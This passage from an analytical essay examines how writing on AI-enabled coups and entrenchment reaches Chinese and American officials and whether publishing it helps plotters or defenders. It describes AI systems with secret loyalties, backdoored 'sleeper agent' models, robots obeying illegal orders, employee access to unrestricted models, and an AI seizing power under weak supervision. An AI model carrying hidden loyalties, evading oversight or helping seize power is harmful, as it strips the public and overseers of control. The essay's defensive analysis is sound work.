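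### Estimates of its size

Estimates of the system's staff range from about 16,000 to more than 100,000, partly because they count different people in different years. In January 2021 Hannas and Chang, writing for CSET, put the total at about 100,000. In May 2022 CSET's director, Murdick, gave a figure of more than 60,000 in *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*.

| Year | Staff | Who is included | Source |
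|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 60,000 | Full-time workers in institutes and in about 3,000 small units at companies and laboratories | *China's Use of Open Sources* |
| 1995 | about 20,000 | Staff of 433 institutes | *China's Use of Open Sources* |
| 2005 | 15,782 | Staff of 353 institutes | *China's Use of Open Sources* |
| Published 2021 | about 100,000 | Collectors, analysts and field operatives | CSET |
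| Published 2022 | more than 60,000 | Collectors and analysts | Murdick |

Murdick may have left out the field operatives, or he may have repeated the 1985 figure, which came from a former director of ISTIC's Shanghai branch. The larger number also changed as people repeated it. A summary of the Wall Street Journal's *Rise of Open-Source Intelligence Tests U.S. Spies* (2022) describes all 100,000 as analysts. The Washington Times (2023) quotes Hannas telling a House panel that China had more than 100,000 professionals "by their admission". CSET was recommending that the United States build its own monitoring center, so its researchers had some reason to prefer a high estimate, though that doesn't make it wrong.

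The exact number hardly matters for AI strategy. Even if only one in 1,000 of the 15,782 people in the 2005 count had read foreign strategic writing, there would have been about 16 readers, enough to cover every major Western essay on AI and power. China clearly has the capacity to read this literature, but it is unclear whether anyone with influence over decisions reads it.

### Translations for officials only

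The Chinese state has long kept some foreign political writing for selected readers. In the early 1960s, state publishers issued translations for internal circulation, partly because the party wanted material for its polemics against Soviet and Yugoslav communism. The translations included Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and *The New Class*, in which the former Yugoslav leader Milovan Djilas argues that communist officials had become a privileged ruling class. Like today's writing on entrenchment, both books analyze how a small group gains power over everyone else, so they are a fairly close precedent.

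Chinese officials seem to have had foreign political analysis translated mainly so they could rebut it. During the Cultural Revolution, copies of the translated books got into private hands, and young people passed them around. Some later said the books had made them doubt what the party taught. So in at least one case, the party's translations helped its critics.

Outsiders know about these translations because copies survived and readers wrote memoirs. If a Chinese ministry has translated a 2025 essay on AI for a few hundred officials, foreigners may not learn of it for decades. Chinese specialists on the United States can also read such essays in English, which would leave no translation to find.

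### Four American essays in Chinese

The best evidence of how Chinese audiences receive recent AI writing comes from commercial media and personal accounts. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyzes 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays. The essays are "Situational Awareness" (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang; "AI 2027" (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues; and "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

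| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources found | State-linked coverage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | How the United States could keep its lead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | None |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | How rival states could deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Discussion by a state-backed think tank |
| "AI 2027" | A scenario in which the United States and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Article in The Paper, a state media outlet |
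| "The Adolescence of Technology" | The main risks from powerful AI, and defenses against them | More than 20 | Article in The Paper |

Even the state-linked coverage drew heavily on the work of private editors. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which covers the first days after the essay came out in April 2025, traces The Paper's article to AI Era, a technology account on the messaging service WeChat. AI Era posted the article less than a day after the essay appeared, and the financial site Sina Finance carried it before The Paper did. The article's timeline left out everything about China. The Paper's republication shows that an editor at a state outlet thought the article fit to publish, but not that any official had asked for it.

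The translators mostly served investors, technology workers and curious members of the public. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". The early survey found only one full Chinese translation of "AI 2027". Its publisher credited the translation to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, and 105 people had viewed it.

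About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essays, but readers were less neutral. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, some called "AI 2027" semi-science fiction meant to influence American policy, and many objected to its portrayal of China. One reader took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns. This fits Weyland's theory of attention fairly well, since the argument hadn't changed but its author had become a vivid example of someone who profited from it.

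Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is central to the essays. AI Frontiers attributes most of the omissions to individual writers and editors, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources discuss these passages openly. Chinese readers who don't know English often got the technical forecast without the politics, while a state analyst could read the full originals. Counts of translations and views are good evidence of access and public attention, but weak evidence of what officials know.

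"Superintelligence Strategy" is unusual because its argument depends on governments paying attention. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation in which any state that tries to gain sole control of advanced AI can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, and this threat can't deter a government that hasn't heard of it. The essay had the fewest Chinese sources of the four, but a discussion in one think tank with access to ministers would serve its purpose better than a million views on WeChat. Nobody has published evidence that the discussion reached a minister. If it did, the minister might also have read the proposal as a sign that Washington was considering sabotage, although Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his co-authors were writing as private citizens.

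The survey covered only those four texts. China was among the countries that nominated experts to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, so Chinese officials could learn of the report's arguments from their own nominee without waiting for a translation. For American government documents, SOAS's *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals About China's Foreign Policy* (2026) finds so much Chinese commentary that it calls the result "overcapacity". Experts close to trade and diplomacy looked for possible deals, while those in military and security institutions paid more attention to alliances and technology controls. A leader who learns about a foreign text from such experts gets an account that partly reflects their institutions' existing concerns.

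### Safety, competition and control

Some Chinese officials and scholars take part in international discussions of AI safety and have presumably read some of the literature. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven top leaders warned at Davos against unrestrained AI competition, and that leading Chinese institutions launched an association they presented as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a fairly clear case of learning from abroad, but its founders could have copied the existing British and American institutes without studying the arguments for them.

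Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who studies Chinese AI regulation, describes a plausible route from foreign texts to Chinese rules, in which academics, journalists and company researchers digest international debates and pass ideas to regulators. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses his phrase "world of ideas" for this group. Confirming that a particular essay took this route would require evidence that drafters discussed it and then changed a draft rule.

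An older and better-known example of reading for competition is the national AI plan that the State Council published in July 2017. Hannas and Chang quote its passages on recruiting foreign experts and buying foreign companies. American commentators noticed that the plan resembled reports on AI that the Obama White House had published in late 2016. The drafters had quite likely read those reports, since governments study one another's strategies, and may have taken a format and some headings from them. But a Go match probably did more than any report to make AI a priority. Many Chinese people watched the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo went on to beat the top Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017.

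Arguments about AI safety can also support domestic control. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a senior legal scholar's proposal to let the central government pause AI systems that pose existential risks. Western advocates of AI safety have asked for similar powers. In China, this power would give the party another means of disciplining private companies, whatever the scholar intended. The similarity doesn't establish that he took the idea from foreign writing, and "existential" may be the newsletter's translation of a Chinese term with a broader meaning.

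Outsiders have the same trouble interpreting actions. In a Stanford University DigiChina *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference, one contributor considered reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open AI models. The contributor couldn't tell whether the motive was concern about AI systems with the wrong goals or fear of leaking technology. Officials could cite Western safety research to justify the restrictions in either case.

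### Chinese discussion of AI-enabled coups

A ruling party has good reason to study how someone might use AI to seize power, but little reason to publish its conclusions. "AI 2027" includes scenarios of a coup against the Communist Party and of a democratic revolution in China. The early survey found that Chinese coverage left these parts out. One video followed most of the story faithfully but skipped the anti-government protests. Censors had not blocked the original site. The survey attributes this to the site's small audience, since censors care most about material that could bring crowds onto the streets.

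The general idea did reach Chinese readers. One technology account summarized Amodei's warning about misuse of AI "for seizing power" but left out his comments on China, and the Wall Street News translation kept his general discussion of authoritarian misuse. Both versions removed the accusation against the party but kept the explanation of how AI could be misused, which is the part that someone planning such misuse, or a security official worried about it, would need.

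Neither survey looked for Chinese writing on AI-enabled coups, and neither covered party journals, military periodicals or restricted documents, where one would expect to find it. Their samples contain no example of a Chinese state body discussing the subject, but that would probably be true even if such discussions take place. There is also no known Chinese state translation of a Western report on AI-enabled coups, but for the same reasons this is weak evidence that none exists.

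If officials read this literature, they most likely do so to learn how to prevent coups. Xi reportedly blamed the Soviet collapse partly on the party's loss of control over the army, so an official might ask how a general or a technology company could use AI against the party. The policy reports that describe such dangers also recommend safeguards, such as spreading control of AI systems among several institutions. A one-party state would have to adapt this advice heavily, because its leaders want to keep rivals from gaining control without accepting limits on their own power.

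### Chinese writing in English

Chinese writing on AI is also translated into English, mostly by universities, think tanks and newsletters. CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, translate Chinese documents, and CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI* pairs several on AI risk and national security with commentary by American analysts. In *China's AI Strategy*, which a newsletter translated, the scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and sees China's AI industry as more resilient. An American official who reads only "Situational Awareness" might assume that Beijing is also racing to superintelligence, and Di's essay would give him some reason to doubt it.

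Information also flows the other way, and in one well-documented case a state published its own weaknesses. In April 2018, days after the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily began a series of 35 articles on technologies that China had to import. The first was on photolithography machines, which print circuits on chips. The articles expressed fear that foreign powers could "strangle" China by cutting off supplies. Four years later Murdick gave the full list of technologies to the US Senate's intelligence committee.

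In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The articles were accessible and had drawn attention by then, but they probably made little difference to the decision. American officials had already pressed the Dutch government to stop sales of the most advanced photolithography machines, and they could learn from the manufacturers how much China depended on those machines. The series was written for Chinese readers and may have mattered more in China, where it gave officials and engineers a list of things to work on.

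American access to Chinese writing has worsened in some ways. The US government's translation service, once called the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, used to supply scholars as well as officials. Cheng (2020), in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, reports that its material is now available only on government-approved computers. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) describes Beijing's tighter controls on information that foreigners could use and warns that American analysts will have more trouble with open sources. These controls also make it harder to find the party journals and ministry studies that might cite a Western text on AI, so evidence that Chinese officials use such texts could become scarcer even if they use them more.

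## What the record predicts about published analysis of AI-enabled entrenchment

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups*, probably the fullest public account of how a few people could use AI to take over a country. They wrote about future systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and said the danger depended on AI becoming much more capable than it was at the time. They identified three risk factors: AI workforces that obey only their leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

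Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help him. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only him would no longer have to worry about their refusal. In one scenario, a head of state demands during a military crisis that new combat robots obey his orders. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

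A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the public while working for one person. The head of an AI company that had replaced its researchers with AI could order that AI to build the same loyalty into every later model, including models that armies buy. Exclusive access is simpler, because a few executives or officials only need to keep the best systems for themselves. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1 per cent of a future company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million very capable people plotting for him.

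To prevent this, Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to forbid their models to help with coups, audit the models for secret loyalties, and adopt security measures that even senior executives can't get around. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They also recommend making AI's strategic abilities widely available, since these are dangerous mainly when only one side has them, and having several public bodies oversee military abilities that are too dangerous to release.

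### Worries about publishing it

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries that publicity could give power-seekers ideas, harden opposition among people who stand to gain from concentrated power, or start a scramble in which people try to seize power because they expect others to. She calls the subject "a bit of a minefield" and advises most people, for now, to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly.

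Powell and Bell found that threatened leaders often react to coups abroad with preemptive repression, which gives some support to the idea of a scramble. Reading a report is much less alarming than seeing a neighbor overthrown, but a president who sincerely feared a coup by an AI company could still end up with the kind of control over AI that the report warns against.

Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argued about how bad a human takeover would be. The summary posted there claims that working to prevent coups is worthwhile even if a takeover by people is only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI. One commenter replied that a human takeover that prevented an AI takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity". Another answer was that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with little human supervision,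 which could make it easy for the AI to take power.

Nobody in this discussion was proposing a coup, but a plotter who had to persuade generals or engineers could borrow the argument that a takeover would make the world safer by preventing something worse. In Brazil, Bolsonaro's circle similarly kept a scholar's reading of the constitution that made military intervention look lawful.

Later writing has mostly repeated the report's ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions that automated armies could make coups more likely and refers readers to the same three researchers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage on secret loyalties. Davidson has also explained the argument on several podcasts, including the Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments with Tom Davidson*. Because the ideas are already available in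 these other sources, withdrawing the report now would achieve almost nothing.

Publishing an analysis of AI-enabled entrenchment in 2025 may have mattered more than publishing one on ordinary coups, which would have joined decades of similar work. In September of that year, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls her article one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. There were few other researchers who might have published the same analysis a month later.

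Reasonable criticism may push later writers towards more detail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting either has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. A convincing explanation would have to describe how particular courts, auditors or commanders could fail to stop a takeover. Hadshar considers detailed threat models of this kind easier to misuse.

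### Choosing a comparison

Different kinds of earlier text suggest different predictions.

| Comparison | What happened in earlier cases | Prediction for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Coup handbook | General Oufkir reportedly owned Luttwak's book, but he already had experience and troops | Some people who want power will read it, and it will seldom decide what they do |
| Civil-resistance manual | Governments denounced Gene Sharp's work more visibly than they learned from it | Governments will cite the danger to justify controls they already want |
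| Technical paper | Companies turned published methods into products for buyers who never read the research | Little direct use, because the report contains no working method |
| Consultant's memo | Clients read it and followed the parts that suited them | Leaders will pay attention if their own advisers pass it on, and will use it selectively |

Luttwak's coup handbook is a poor comparison for Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's work, despite the similar subject, because they wrote for people who might prevent a coup. Their purpose is closer to Sharp's, and hostile readers can get both kinds of text for free. But Sharp wrote for people without power, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask people with power to accept limits on that power.

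Sharp's manual is probably the best precedent for how presidents and ministers will respond. The record suggests that they will use the report mainly to protect themselves, and sometimes as a pretext. Some may also accept the recommended limits, though none of the earlier cases shows a ruler doing that because of something he read.

The leaders of AI companies are a different audience because they employ people who can build things from published research. Kalluri and colleagues showed that patents for surveillance technology often cite computer-vision papers, and an AI company could similarly use technical research on hiding behavior in a model. *AI-enabled coups* cites such research, including a demonstration of AI "sleeper agents". An engineer looking for a method would go to those papers, which predate the report, but the report could still give an executive the idea of asking for one.

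A public report isn't tailored to one reader's situation the way a consultant's memo is, but an AI model with access to the report can adapt it to that situation.

### Readers who already hold power

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was lead author of the AI scenario "AI 2027". In one of its two endings, a small committee of officials and executives ends up controlling the most powerful AI.

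This is better evidence of attention than the story about Oufkir's study, because it comes from the reader himself, but it is weak evidence of use. In the same interview, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development if China might carry on, but American politicians had already been worrying about Chinese competition for years. His remark also doesn't show that he or his staff have read anything about AI-enabled coups.

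People who run AI companies are probably even easier to reach. At least one of them, Dario Amodei, already knows the idea, since he has published his own warning about it.

### The four steps in numbers

Suppose 100 people hold positions from which they might use AI to seize power. The report is free online, so all of them have access to it, and five read it. One in ten of those readers did not already have the idea, and one in five of that group can act on it. The report would then make a difference for 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.1 people on average, or one in every 1,000 people in such positions.

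Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, so which one matters most depends on how wrong each could be. The next table changes one number at a time and holds the others fixed. All the values are invented.

| Number changed | Low guess | High guess | People out of 100 for whom the text matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who read it | 2 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 0.04 to 1 |
| Readers who lacked the idea | 1 in 50 | 3 in 10 | 0.02 to 0.3 |
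| Those readers who can act on it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Readership affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 25 between the low and high guesses. A book about coups would be extraordinary if it reached half of the relevant people, but writing on AI conceivably could, since many of them work in the industry.

The numbers also depend on each other, because people who read about AI and power are more likely to have had the idea already. If 50 people read the report but only one in 50 of them lacked the idea, the result would be 0.2, only twice the original figure. But "lacked the idea" should include readers who had heard of it but never thought of it as something they could do. Bostrom's attention hazard applies to them, and nobody knows how many there are.

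### AI models as readers and advisers

In most historical cases, someone had to find a text, translate it and work out what it meant for their own country. AI models can now help with all three, and people working for governments use them. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently of Chinese origin, whose users had asked ChatGPT to look up information about American think tanks and to translate and analyze screenshots of English-language documents. The users also had it fix code for a tool that monitored social media. In October OpenAI reported banning accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk.

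These cases are fairly good evidence that some people who do surveillance work for a state will ask a foreign chatbot for help with it. They don't show anyone asking how to keep a ruler in power. OpenAI could report them only because it can see what its users type. It would not see requests to a model that people download and run on their own computers, so the most sensitive requests are the least likely to appear in such reports.

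A good AI adviser would raise the share of readers who can act on an idea. It could have warned Yanukovych that Russian methods might backfire in Ukraine. But someone who asks a model how to seize power already has the idea. The model will also have been trained on many texts about coups and repression, so any one of them adds little to its answer. Leaving a chapter out of a report therefore does little to limit the advice, and the developer's rules about what the model may help with matter much more.

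Those rules may not bind people inside the company. Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his impression was that employees of leading AI companies could fairly easily get a version of the AI that follows any instruction. A company leader could consult such a version privately, and it would have no fear of dismissal or deportation, unlike the advisers Jones interviewed in the Gulf.

An outside ruler might get worse advice from AI. Hadshar warns in her 80,000 Hours profile that AI advisers could be subtly biased in favor of the companies that built them. A president who used a foreign company's model to plan his political survival would also reveal his plans to that company.

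### Fewer accomplices and no example to follow

Most of the failed plots in the record did not fail for lack of ideas. A captain stopped answering Sanneh's calls, two Brazilian commanders refused to support Bolsonaro, and many South Korean soldiers carried out Yoon's orders half-heartedly. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson finds Naunihal Singh's account of coups fairly convincing but argues that AI could make human support less necessary. He thinks current law might allow an army to program its robots simply to obey the commander-in-chief.

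A plan matters more if it no longer depends on what hundreds of officers decide. In the numerical example, the share of readers who can act might then rise well above one in five. But the increase would come only from people who controlled such systems, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with robots. For a colonel without access to advanced AI, the old record should still be a good guide.

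There is also no AI-enabled coup on record to study. Weyland's theory suggests that most rulers will ignore written warnings until there is one. But the few who read them will have nothing else to learn from, so a text could influence them more than a book about protest influences a police chief who has seen many protests. Plotters and defenders would probably learn more from the first real attempt, if they noticed it, than from the report.

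A fictional scenario may partly take the place of a real event, since it gives readers dates, characters and a plot. The Alignment Forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* ends with a story about Dr. Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project, who builds secret loyalties into military systems and surrounds the White House with robots. If Weyland is right, more people will remember Dr. Reeves than the recommendations on buying from several suppliers. That would help the warning reach legislators, but it would also spread the idea to officials who run such projects.

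Published analysis will matter less if entrenchment happens without a plan, because the people involved won't need a blueprint. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that he thinks a company leader is more likely to follow incentives, gaining a little more power at each step, than to plan a takeover from the start. Hadshar was less sure when Qureshi interviewed her in December 2025. She found the line between structural and deliberate forces confusing, but thought powerful people would probably end up strategically trying to concentrate power. In that case, more people would be looking for ideas.

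Yoon's declaration of martial law took planning, while Chávez and his successor removed Venezuela's checks on power over many years. Gradual change is easier to miss, and a published description of the typical steps could help people around the leader recognize them.

### What defenders gain

The best-documented readers of coup scholarship in this record are people trying to prevent coups. Davidson used Singh's book, and *AI-enabled coups* cites Erica De Bruin's research on rival armed forces and thanks her for her comments. Plotters have more reason to hide their reading, so the record may understate how much they read, but published research has clearly passed the first three steps for one group of defenders.

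Defenders are slower to act. For example, legislators, generals and suppliers would all have to agree to limit how many autonomous weapons one person may command. But defenders have some time, because the danger depends on future AI. Davidson expects safeguards to be easiest to introduce early. A company that starts monitoring how its staff use its models has no obvious reason to exempt the chief executive, and he has no reason to object if he isn't planning to misuse them. Once monitoring is routine, removing it would look suspicious.

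Some developers have adopted rules like those the report recommends. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them to help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic could have reached this rule on its own, so this doesn't show that the report influenced the company. Anthropic could still train another model without the rule.

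In April 2026 Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to selected partners, including Apple and JP Morgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first. The report recommends something similar for hacking abilities. But one private company decided who could prepare, so this also gave a few people exclusive access to a powerful system.

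Other safeguards have the same problem. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for secret loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but would also stop a well-meaning company from secretly building in a way to disable its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight of AI companies makes a company coup harder, but may make it easier for officials to abuse their position. Tools that help citizens coordinate could also help plotters. So defenders gain less from the report if they use it only against the group they already distrust.

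A second invented example compares the gains with the harm. Suppose 200 people worldwide could use AI to seize power somewhere, and each has a 0.1 in 100 chance of getting a usable idea from the report. On average, 0.2 of them would get one. If one in 50 people with such an idea would try it and one in four attempts would succeed, publication adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a takeover. If that chance would otherwise be 2 per cent, defenders who read the report need to reduce it by only a twentieth to make up for the harm. If it would otherwise be 0.2 per cent, they need to halve it.

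The case for publishing is therefore stronger for people who think a takeover is fairly likely anyway. Someone who considers a takeover far-fetched should expect little benefit from the warning, but also few attempts and fewer successes. The example also leaves out leaders who already had the idea and act first because of the publicity.

### Which features of a text matter

The earlier cases suggest that some features make a text about entrenchment more dangerous.

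- **Working parts.** Code, datasets and trained models help people who ignore the accompanying argument, and copies survive withdrawal, as with Microsoft's face dataset.
- **A weakness that nobody can repair quickly.** A description of how one named institution could fail is useful at once to an insider, while reform may take years.
- **A respectable justification.** Legal commentary was among the few kinds of writing that planners of a modern coup attempt demonstrably kept. An argument that one person's control would be safer could serve the same purpose.
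- **An official sponsor.** Russian officials could present RAND's study as an American plan because the US Army had paid for it.

A text is probably safer if it describes a general mechanism that is already public, or a specific weakness after the people responsible have fixed it. It is also safer if many different readers can act on it. For example, an employee can ask whether anyone monitors the chief executive's use of the company's models, and a legislator can ask how many suppliers an army has. These questions are less useful to a leader, who already knows the answers.

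A president who wanted to rule alone could use a list of safeguards to decide which auditor to dismiss first. But he would usually know who was in his way without the list, while the legislators who would have to defend the auditor might not know this without it.
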